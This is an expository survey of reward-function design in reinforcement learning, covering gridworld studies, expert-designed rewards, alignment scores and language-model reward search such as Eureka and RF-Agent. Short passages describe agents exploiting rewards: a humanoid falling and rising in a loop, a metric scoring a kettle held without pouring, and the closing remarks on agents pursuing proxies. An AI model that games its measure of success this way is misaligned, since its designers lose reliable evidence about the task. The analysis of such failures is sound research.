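A reward function consists of four values, listed here in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry and not thirsty, fed and thirsty, fed and not thirsty. Booth and colleagues chose each value from 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1, then removed combinations that obviously reward an agent for staying at the water. They report that 5,196 remained, although the exclusion rule as printed would leave 3,996. The winner of the 2009 search, [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], was not a candidate because −0.01 is not one of the nine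 values.

They had three hypotheses:

1. Some reward functions work well in one learning context and badly in another.
2. The best reward function in one context is not the best in another.
3. The rankings of reward functions in different contexts are uncorrelated.

### Changing the discount factor or learning rate

For each setting, Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward function for 2,000 episodes. They used a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a learning rate α of 0.05 as standard, and also tried discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.25.

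They then took the reward functions whose results differed most between settings and trained 1,000 new agents with each. All nine differences they retested this way were statistically significant. The table shows six of them, with the midpoints of the published intervals converted to fed steps per 200-step episode, averaged over the whole of training:

| Reward function | Fed steps in one setting | Fed steps in the other |
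|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 6.3 (γ = 0.99) | 47.1 (γ = 0.8) |
| [−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1] | 11.2 (γ = 0.99) | 47.9 (γ = 0.8) |
| [−1, −0.5, 1, 0] | 10.7 (γ = 0.99) | 26.6 (γ = 0.8) |
| [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] | 2.6 (γ = 0.99) | 46.7 (γ = 0.5) |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 49.6 (γ = 0.99) | 5.0 (γ = 0.5) |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 13.8 (α = 0.25) | 38.9 (α = 0.05) |

Optimistic initialization probably explains the first row. The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gives −1 at every step, plus 1.1 when the agent is fed and not thirsty. Wiewiora's result on shaping implies that the constant −1 has nearly the same effect as raising every initial Q-value by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 5 at 0.8.

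This optimism also takes much longer to wear off with a discount factor of 0.99 than with 0.8. When all the entries are too high together, each update removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the excess, so an entry needs about 2,000 updates to lose nearly two-thirds of it at 0.99, compared with 100 at 0.8. Even the 4 × 4 grid has 384 entries (16 squares × 4 bodily conditions × 6 actions), and updating each one that many times takes about 768,000 steps at 0.99 and 38,400 at 0.8. Training lasted 400,000 steps, so the agents with the higher discount factor were probably still trying everything out when training ended.

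The fifth row shows the opposite pattern because a low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. This reward function penalizes a hungry agent slightly more when it is not thirsty. If the food is five steps from the water, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 loses about 0.10 in discounted reward by drinking and walking to the food but gains less than 0.04 from the meals, so it does better by staying thirsty. At a discount factor of 0.99, the meals keep 95 percent of their value over five steps, so the small penalty hardly matters.

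To test the second hypothesis, Booth and colleagues took the best reward function for one setting and compared it, in that setting, with the top three from another. Each comparison used 1,000 new agents per reward function. The supposed best was significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. It lost the other two to [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], a plain fitness-based reward that treats thirst as irrelevant:

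| Setting | Best in the original search | Its fed steps in the retest | Fed steps with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| γ = 0.8, α = 0.05 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 43.8 | 53.6 |
| γ = 0.5, α = 0.05 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| γ = 0.99, α = 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 38.3 | 26.9 |

At a discount factor of 0.8, the fitness-based reward beat the reward that the original search had ranked best by 22 percent. The search's choice had probably scored well by chance with the ten agents used to test it. These retests give no good evidence that the best reward changes with the discount factor, but they show that it changes with the learning rate, because the fitness-based reward was clearly better at a learning rate of 0.05 and clearly worse at 0.25.

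Unlike Singh and colleagues in 2009, Booth and colleagues did not tune the learning and exploration rates for each reward function, so a function could rank low just because its values were too large for the learning rate.

### Changing the algorithm

Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN is a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a network. A2C and PPO train a network to choose actions directly, and also learn an estimate of value to guide that training. Training one of these agents took between 3 and 11 minutes, so the researchers tested only 107 reward functions, all written by human experts. Each made the right behavior optimal when food and water were close together.

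The most extreme case was the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Over 5,000 episodes, DDQN agents were fed on an average of 232,055 steps and A2C agents on only 107. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 new agents of each type, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by nearly half, as one would expect when retesting the most extreme of many noisy results, but it was still large.

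The best reward function differed between the two algorithms in five of the six pairs. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with [0, 0, 1, 1], the measure of success itself, without any of the experts' additions.

For the third hypothesis, Booth and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ. Apart from a correction for ties, τ is the share of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

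| Contexts compared | Reward functions | τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

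A τ of 0.07 means that in about 53.5 percent of pairs of reward functions, the same one is better under both discount factors, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the learner matters. Each score is an average over only ten agents, and the corners that hold food and water are random, so two batches of ten agents with identical settings would rank the 5,196 reward functions somewhat differently. Booth and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would show how high τ could be if the learner made no difference. Noise may change the order of the 107 reward functions more easily, because they had already passed a test of whether they encode the task and so may differ less in quality. The retests with 1,000 agents are much stronger evidence that a reward can succeed with one learner and fail with another.

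### Rewards that experts write by hand

People, rather than automated searches, design most reward functions. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error to refine their latest reward function. To see this in practice, the researchers gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, including 17 doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could in the hungry-thirsty world. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions each.

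Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 percent) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the optimal policy for each reward function and measuring how often that policy kept the agent fed. Twenty-five of the 30 reward functions led to the right behavior when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

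The usual cause was that participants rated how good each condition was and used the ratings as rewards. One participant, who thought quenching thirst matters more than eating, assigned 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. The optimal policy for this reward is to drink forever, because an agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 at every step, while one that leaves to find food risks many steps at −1. Although 83 percent of participants reasoned by rating conditions, only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

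Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) overfitted their reward functions. The 22 had each tried more than one reward function and submitted one that encoded the task at least in the easy layout. The researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents with every reward function each participant had tried. They counted a submission as overfit if one of the participant's rejected reward functions beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps with at least one algorithm. One participant rejected a reward function that gave DDQN agents 138,092 fed steps and submitted one that gave them 1,031.

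This measure is fairly lenient, because 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode. It also covers only half the definition of overfitting, because the researchers did not check whether the submitted reward was better with the participant's own algorithm and settings. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 percent) had overfitted.

We can infer little about automated search from the human results. A program that scores each reward function by fitness would reject one that leaves the agent drinking forever, if the sampled environments include layouts where this happens. If it tested only layouts with food and water in adjacent corners, it could make the same mistake as the participants.

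### Checking a reward without training an agent

Later researchers have used the hungry-thirsty world to test tools that help people choose rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It uses Kendall's τ to measure how closely a person's ranking of several examples of behavior matches the ranking of the same examples by their total discounted reward under the reward function.

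They illustrate the score with a self-driving car. A reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car, while a person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

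In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a 4 × 4 hungry-thirsty world. They picked the better one 65 percent of the time from the reward values alone, 93 percent with the coefficient, and 95 percent with the coefficient and a chart. To reduce the risk of overfitting, the researchers determined which reward was better by averaging results over Q-learning and two closely related algorithms, each with 18 combinations of learning and exploration rates.

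The study's 17 reward functions can fail in two ways, depending on the value they assign to being hungry and not thirsty. The five that assign a positive value averaged only 1.1 to 1.6 fed steps per episode at the end of training. The other twelve averaged 30 to 52, with standard deviations of 34 to 44, so their success depended heavily on the learner and its settings. Eleven of the study's twelve pairs compared a reward from one group with a reward from the other, so the coefficient mainly helped people spot rewards that make drinking an end in itself.

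That fault does not stop every learner from doing well. In the earlier study, DDQN did very well with the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which has the same fault.

The coefficient cannot predict which of several sound rewards a particular agent will learn from quickly. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change it. It therefore gives [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] and [0, 0, 0, 1.1] the same score, even though the first makes a Q-learning agent far more optimistic about untried actions.

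Choosing between two finished reward functions is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

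*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes a simplified version of the 2009 search in a framework for comparing reward-design methods. It reports that most of the 30 design choices it tests bring no clear benefit across tasks and methods.

### Dark Room and Windy

To test whether a reward works in another world, Sorg and colleagues built two foraging worlds, each with one place the agent cannot model correctly. The agent plans with unlimited depth and learns by counting, like the one that searched for hidden worms. It keeps separate models of its own location, the worm's location and its hunger. Moves fail one time in ten.

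In Dark Room, the worm moves back and forth between the two right-hand corners. The shortest route between them passes through a dark room of two squares that look the same to the agent. With a fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering the room and leaving by the side it entered, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

In Windy, the obstacle is a fan that always blows away from the worm. On the fan's square, the agent's move fails 95 percent of the time and the wind carries the agent away from the worm. The agent's model of its own movement ignores the worm's location, so it cannot represent how the wind's direction depends on it. With a fitness-based reward, the agent tries to push past the fan, although walking around it is quicker.

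The candidate rewards combined three features:

$$r=\beta_F\,\phi_F+\beta_\delta\,\phi_\delta+\beta_n\,\phi_n$$

The first feature marks eating, as in the hidden-worm experiment. The second measures how wrong the agent's model has recently been about a transition. The third is large for actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as the agent tries them more, so that the agent builds a model before it starts avoiding places where the model predicts poorly.

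The error feature has to distinguish a bad model from chance. Suppose a move succeeds 90 percent of the time and the model correctly predicts this. The error is +0.1 after each success and −0.9 after each failure, so it averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero. The agent keeps a running average of the errors and squares it. The squared average stays small when the model is right, even if the world is random, and grows when the model is systematically wrong.

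Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights in each world, then tested both sets of weights in both worlds. They also tested a rounded version. Each result is an average over 200 trials of 200,000 steps:

| Reward | Weights (eating, model error, novelty) | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy, worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behavior | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Fitness-based | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
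| Best found in Dark Room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found in Windy | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Optimal | none | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Swapping the rewards did not lower performance in Dark Room and lowered it by about 3 percent in Windy. With the swapped reward, agents in Windy still reached 95 percent of the optimum, compared with 41 percent with the fitness-based reward. In Dark Room, the "optimal" agent is the best one that avoids the dark room, so an agent that remembered which half of the room it was in might do better.

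The two searches had found almost the same reward, so the swap was not a hard test. As directions in three-dimensional space, the two sets of weights are less than 3 degrees apart. This close agreement between separate searches is more interesting than the result of the swap. But Sorg and colleagues designed both worlds around the same problem, a badly modeled shortcut with a longer way around it, and they call the result "small and preliminary". A harder test would be a world where the agent had to pass through a badly modeled place to reach food, since the large penalty might keep it from getting there.

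### Acrobot

Sorg and colleagues also tried Acrobot, a standard problem they had not designed. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at its elbow. The agent has to swing the tip above a line that is the length of one part above the fixed joint. Fitness is the negative of the number of steps needed for 50 such swings.

The agent used Q-learning. Because the arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, it divided the range of each into k bins and treated values in the same bin as identical. Fewer bins let the agent generalize more broadly and leave it less to learn, but they also make it confuse situations that differ. Sorg and colleagues repeated the search at several values of k, using rewards that combined a constant with the tip's height h, which ranges from −1 to 1.

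The best reward found was about −0.1 + h at every resolution. It beat the fitness-based reward at every resolution except k = 2, where the agent's value estimates were too crude to make use of height. At many resolutions, changing the reward helped more than changing k. Only the learner varied in this experiment, not the world, so the result is an example of one reward suiting several learners.

The reward could still lead a more capable agent to avoid finishing the task. The goal is at a height of 0.5, so an agent that held the tip just below that height would collect almost 0.4 at every step. This agent does not discount future rewards, so it would earn more by staying there forever than by finishing. Holding the arm there is presumably too hard for a Q-learning agent with 50 episodes of practice.

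### Why some rewards carried over

These results probably differ partly because the rewards served different purposes. In Dark Room and Windy, the agent's model had a fault that more experience could not repair. The penalty for model error applied wherever that fault appeared, so it worked in both worlds. Booth and colleagues' learners had no comparable fault and could learn from the fitness measure alone. Rewards that encoded the task differed mainly in how quickly agents learned from them, which depends on how the size of the rewards fits the learning rate, the discount factor and the starting values.

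The form of a reward may also affect how widely it works. A reward for avoiding places where the agent's model is wrong makes sense in many worlds, while a table that includes a value for being hungry and not thirsty applies to only one. Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of form, because Sorg and colleagues did not try their model-error reward with other learners, and Booth and colleagues did not try their reward tables in other worlds.

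Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, provide some evidence that a reward can use descriptive features and still not suit different learners. They trained PPO agents on Lunar Lander and varied one reward weight and one learner setting at a time, with 100 values of each. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed greatly with the learner's settings. The best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed, apparently because the tilting term made little difference to learning.

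A designer who changes the learner should therefore expect to search for the reward again, preferably together with the learner's settings. Dierkes and colleagues compared this joint search with separate searches that had the same computing budget. On a simulated humanoid trained with SAC, another deep-learning algorithm, the score for distance walked was 3,273 with the standard reward and settings. Tuning only the settings raised it to 4,881, tuning only the reward to 5,284, and tuning both to 6,033. The advantage of tuning both was smaller or absent on easier tasks. For a four-legged robot trained with PPO, tuning only the settings gave 8,111, slightly more than the 8,049 from tuning both.

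## Searched reward functions in larger learning systems

Researchers have since searched for rewards in Atari games and simulated robots, where neural networks replace tables of values. As in the gridworlds, searched rewards usually train agents better than the task's own score does, and some give credit for exploration or intermediate steps. There is much less evidence about whether these rewards suit only the learner used in the search.

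### Learning a reward by gradient

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the earlier gradient methods for planners to agents that learn with deep networks. The task's own score, which they call extrinsic reward, plays the role of fitness. A second network produces an additional, intrinsic reward for each observation and action. If θ stands for the parameters of the policy and η for those of the intrinsic reward, each round makes two updates:

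$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex+in}}(\theta),\qquad \eta'=\eta+\beta\,\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

The algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of both rewards. It then calculates how a small change in each reward parameter would have altered that update, and adjusts the parameters so that the next update raises the task's score.

Agents with the learned reward outscored ordinary A2C agents on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10 percent on nine, with five runs of 50 million steps each. This comparison favored the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues searched over two extra settings for each game and reported the best results, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. The learned reward also beat a simpler alternative, a constant bonus for staying alive, on 13 games.

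Their test on five simulated walking robots was fairer, because they did not tune the settings for each robot. The task's reward arrived only every 20 steps. Over ten runs per robot, PPO agents did better with the learned intrinsic reward on four robots and worse on one, a four-legged robot called Ant. When the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone, it did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, better on one and worse on one. The intrinsic reward evidently contained information about the task, since its updates still depended on the task's score.

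### Reward weights for simulated robots

Sorg and colleagues left open whether tuning the learner might help as much as changing the reward. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) compared the two in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*. The standard reward for their robots adds up several terms, such as speed, effort, impact with the ground and staying upright. One search changed the weights on these terms and kept the learner's default settings. The other kept the standard reward and tuned the learner's settings, such as the learning rate and discount factor.

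Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. With the SAC algorithm, each agent trained for 2 million steps, so a full search took 2 billion steps. The search method fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next weights. Faust and colleagues call the method evolutionary, though it has no mutation or crossover.

In one set of tests, fitness was the total standard reward. Searching for new reward weights still beat tuning the learner on all four tasks with SAC and on two of four with PPO. In those cases, agents collected more standard reward by learning from a different reward. When fitness was the distance a humanoid robot traveled, the reward search with SAC beat tuning by 489 percent. Each result is the best of up to 1,000 training runs, so luck inflates the scores of both methods.

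### Language models that write reward code

Those searches could only reweight terms that people had already written. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write the whole reward function as Python code.

1. Give GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables.
2. Request 16 reward functions.
3. Train one PPO agent with each function and score it by a task metric, such as forward speed.
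4. Show the model the best function, with a record of how the metric and each term of the reward changed during training, and request 16 revisions.
5. After five rounds, train five new agents with the best function and report their average score.

They ran this search five times for each of 29 robot tasks. On 24 of them, the resulting rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Removing the record of separate terms lowered the average score on tasks from the IsaacGym simulator by 28.6 percent.

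Eureka revises only the best function from the latest round, so one bad round can lose earlier progress. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every candidate in a tree. It returns to branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and prompts the language model to change terms, adjust weights or combine ideas from several branches.

They also trained agents on the task metric itself, which makes their results a direct test of whether a searched reward is a better training signal. Each search could try 80 reward functions, and five new agents tested the final one:

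| Task | What the metric measures | Metric as reward | Human-written reward | Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka, GPT-4o | RF-Agent, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 0.14 | 6.75 | 4.87 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid | Forward speed | 3.01 | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
| Anymal | Error in velocity, negative | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Quadcopter | Distance from target, negative | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
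| AllegroHand | Successful turns of an object in a row | 0.03 | 11.41 | 13.87 | 22.55 | 24.04 |
| ShadowHand | Successful turns of an object in a row | 0.04 | 8.56 | 10.81 | 12.27 | 14.09 |
| FrankaCabinet | Share of attempts that open the door | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

With GPT-4o, both searches beat the metric on every task, usually by a wide margin. With the weaker model, Eureka barely beat the metric on Humanoid and did no better than it on FrankaCabinet. These searches can do worse than the metric because they consider only the reward functions the language model writes, which may not include the metric itself.

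The metric was also at a disadvantage because Ma and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every reward, and the benchmark's designers had tuned those settings for the human-written ones. Rare rewards cannot explain the metric's poor result on Ant, where it measures forward progress at every step. Different settings might have narrowed the gap. Faust and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point because they tuned the learner for the reward that the searched reward was compared against.

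The newest comparison is in *R2E*, by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026). They keep a pool of the five best reward functions and ask the language model to invent a new one, cautiously repair an existing one, or combine two good ones. Using Qwen3-Max and 80 candidates per search, they report the highest average score on all 14 of their tasks, ahead of human-written rewards, Eureka and RF-Agent.

Their average on six IsaacGym tasks is 2.49, on a scale where the task-level reward scores 0 and the human-written one scores 1. Most of the lead over human designers comes from FrankaCabinet, where the score rose from the human result of 0.12 to 1.00. Without that task the average is 1.36, compared with 1.26 for RF-Agent.

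Comparisons between the papers are even less reliable. The human-written reward for ShadowHand scored 6.94 in Chang and colleagues' tests and 8.56 in Gao and colleagues', although no language model was involved. R2E's score of 8.96 looks like a clear improvement over the first figure but a negligible one over the second.

### Exploration and intermediate steps

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest larger-scale counterpart to the worm experiment. It returns to the 2009 design, in which agents inherit only a reward function. In this version, the reward function is a recurrent network, a kind of neural network with memory, that reads the agent's whole history. The agent learns only from this reward, while gradient ascent adjusts the reward function to raise the task's score over the agent's entire lifetime.

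A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many for the gradient calculation to trace. Zheng and colleagues therefore trace only a few updates and train another network to estimate the score for the rest of the lifetime.

In a world called Random ABC, an episode ends when the agent touches one of three objects. Their values stay fixed for a life of many episodes but differ between lives:

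| Object | Range of values |
|---|---|
| A | −1 to 1 |
| B | −0.5 to 0 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 |

An agent that always chooses C averages 0.25 per episode. Trying A costs something at first, since its average value is zero. But an agent that knows both values and keeps choosing the better object averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(A,C)]=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[C]+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[C^2]\approx 0.40$$

The learned reward made agents try A and C in the first few episodes, avoid B, and then return to whichever of A and C was better. In a world with a hidden goal, it rewarded agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for going straight back to it.

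Another world, with more than 3 billion states, added a key that the agent had to fetch before it could open any box. The key was worth nothing in itself, and agents trained on the task's own reward never learned to open a box. The learned reward function gave reward for fetching the key, and agents trained on it explored nearly as well as possible. This is the same kind of reward as the one for opening empty boxes.

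Nobody supplied a feature for recency or for keys, so these results are better evidence than the worm experiment that a search can discover such rewards. But the network needed the agent's history. When Zheng and colleagues limited it to the current step, performance fell sharply, much as it did for Sorg's agents when their rewards had no information about the past.

Reward functions written by language models also give rewards for intermediate steps. For a task in which two robot hands swing a cup, RF-Agent's search added a reward based on the distance to the handles, then one for steady rotation, then one for steady movement. In an example from Ma and colleagues, where a robot hand has to turn an object, the first reward function mistakenly rewarded the hand for keeping its fingertips away from the object, and a revision rewarded it for moving a fingertip close to it.

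Readable code can still be misleading. The same revision includes an "angular velocity penalty" that deducts less when the object spins fast than when it spins more slowly, although the name suggests the opposite. According to the formula, it deducts almost 0.2 when the speed is just above 0.5, but only about 0.016 at a speed of 1.

These intermediate rewards are weaker evidence of discovery than the reward for fetching a key, because the language model has learned from human writing and code. The instructions also add human knowledge, such as a tip to include a bonus for reaching the goal. *EvoNav* (2026) starts its search for robot navigation rewards from a template that already rewards success and being near the goal, and penalizes collisions. If the best reward function it finds also rewards being near the goal, the search may only have kept that term from the template.

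The rules of the search can also exclude rewards for exploration. Gao and colleagues instructed the model in all their language-model methods to use only variables that the simulator already provides. Unless the simulator records where an agent has been or what it has done, the model cannot write a reward for neglected places or actions.

### Fit to the learner

Faust and colleagues found quite different reward weights for different learners. For distance traveled by the humanoid, the best weight on speed was 2.7 times the weight on impact with SAC, but only 0.23 times with PPO. This suggests that each reward suits its learner, but they did not train PPO with SAC's weights or SAC with PPO's. If many different weights work about equally well, two searches could also end far apart by chance.

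The rewards from Random ABC did transfer to other kinds of agents. Zheng and colleagues learned them with actor-critic agents, which combine a policy with an estimate of value, and then used them successfully to train Q-learning agents. The rewards also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for agents whose controls were reversed, so that "left" moved them right. The rewards worked for these agents because the network bases reward on changes in the agent's situation, whatever action caused them.

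RL², which passes a trained policy network from one life to the next instead of a reward function, outperformed the learned reward on the original task because its agents already knew how to move around. It did poorly when the controls were reversed.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Gulčíková, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that used genetic programming to evolve additional rewards for balancing a pole on a cart. In some cases agents learned up to 15 times faster with these rewards than without them, and the rewards still helped when the physics changed. Randomly generated rewards also helped. Evolution improved on them mainly for PPO agents, and less so for DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning. A searched reward should therefore also have to outperform a random one, but most of the robot studies lack this comparison.

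The language-model searches provide little evidence about the fit between reward and learner, because they test each winning reward with the same PPO learner that they used to select it. Ma and colleagues expect fit to matter, and give it as one reason for showing the language model how training went rather than just a final score. *EvoRS* (2026) takes this further when training language models. It periodically examines how the current reward system scores the model's latest answers and replaces the system if an alternative works better, so the reward changes with the learner.

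### Fewer candidates and noisier scores

The 2009 search scored 54,000 rewards for the boxes world and could show how whole classes of reward compared. Eureka tries 400 per task over its five searches, and RF-Agent and R2E usually try 80, from an unlimited space of possible programs. Their winners are good rewards, but nobody knows how far they are from the best. R2E's own results were still improving with more candidates:

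| Reward functions tried | Ant, speed | AllegroHand, turns in a row | Pen, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 | 0.39 |
| 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 0.90 |
| 120 | 7.98 | 24.40 | 0.95 |

Eureka's scores are also less certain, because it trains one agent per candidate, while the boxes search averaged each candidate's score over 200 lifetimes. If all the candidates were equally good, the highest score from 80 single runs would on average exceed the true score by about 2.4 standard deviations of a single run, compared with about 0.3 for the highest of 54,000 averages.

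Five new agents per winning reward function are enough to show a large gap over the task metric, but often too few to rank the search methods. In tests by Chang and colleagues on ShadowHand, R2E scored 8.96 and RF-Agent 7.97, but the difference is smaller than either method's standard deviation (1.42 and 3.58, respectively).

It is also unclear how much the repeated revisions contribute. Ma and colleagues found that 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of 16, which favors revision, but they did not extend this comparison to all 80 candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search while using far less text from the language model. Its tasks come from mathematics and system optimization, where testing a candidate may take little compute. In reward design, every candidate requires training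 an agent, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method.

### Higher scores from unwanted behavior

A reward search is limited by its measure of success. Faust and colleagues searched for a reward that would make a humanoid robot stand up, using the total standard reward as fitness. The winning reward was the only one that got the robot to stand up fully with SAC, but the robot then fell and stood up again in a loop. Tuning the learner instead of the reward produced a robot that only crouched, but steadily. The search selected the looping behavior because it earned a higher total standard reward.

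Ma and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem with a running humanoid, which they scored by speed. For a second robot, a person described in words what was wrong with its gait after each round. This robot ran more slowly but more stably, and a large majority of the 20 students who watched videos of both preferred it.

Some of the benchmark metrics can count worse failures as successes. One task in the RF-Agent tests is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the metric counts a success whenever the spout is close enough to the bucket. A reward that taught the robot to hold the kettle there without pouring would get a perfect score.

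## What the experiments imply about animals and about agents that pursue proxies

Singh and colleagues built their simulations partly to explain why animals play and explore. The results also bear on an argument in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. According to that argument, choosing learners by a score can produce agents that pursue something other than that score. Both the explanation and the argument include steps that no gridworld can test.

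### Why evolution might reward play

The argument about animals that Singh and colleagues made in 2010 runs roughly as follows.

1. Animals find exploration and play rewarding, and they did not learn this by associating them with food or safety.
2. Evolution must therefore have built these rewards in.
3. Rewarding such behavior can bring a learning agent more fitness than rewarding fitness alone.
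4. Natural selection therefore favors rewards for play and exploration.
5. Food and sex are also rewarding only because they predict reproductive success, so intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in how directly they serve it.

Evidence that these rewards are innate comes from psychology. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any outside reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why the chance to explore is not a secondary reward. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to link exploring with food. The chance to explore also stays rewarding when no primary reward follows it, whereas a secondary reward would lose its power.

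Innate behavior does not have to involve reward, since some innate mechanisms, as Barto notes, just trigger fixed patterns of behavior. But monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and a fixed pattern of looking would not explain why they learn to press it. The case for an innate reward is therefore fairly strong.

The simulations test whether such a reward can raise fitness, and one clear example is enough to show that it can. The agents that practiced on empty boxes and the agents that searched the corridors for worms are both examples. The benefit depends on the agent having limits, but every animal has limited memory, foresight and lifespan.

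It is harder to show that natural selection would favor these rewards in practice. One objection is that nature does not find optimal solutions. Barto replies that an optimization framework is about the process of improvement, and that optimization hardly ever reaches the optimum on large problems anyway. Singh and colleagues likewise say that their argument requires only that some reward functions do better than others.

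This answers the objection about perfection, but selection may also be too weak to establish a reward that helps only a little. The most relevant test is Kanagawa and Doya's simulation of births and deaths. A reward for food evolved reliably, but a strong reward for movement did not, and most runs with poison ended with a reward for eating it. So a useful reward may fail to evolve, and an animal's enjoyment of something doesn't prove that it is useful.

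### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation as a matter of degree

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone acts for a specific outcome, such as food or pay, and intrinsic when the activity is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Both kinds of reward depend on factors inside and outside the animal, so the distinction is not about where the reward comes from. Food is rewarding only to a hungry animal, and Harlow's intrinsically motivated monkeys needed a puzzle in front of them.

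Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Sex is more directly connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict that success, so they say that all primary rewards are, strictly speaking, intrinsic. Barto says in one passage only that the difference "may be one of degree", but states the conclusion without qualification in the chapter's summary. Barto also distinguishes intrinsic rewards by the longer, more complex and less certain causal chain from the behavior to evolutionary success.

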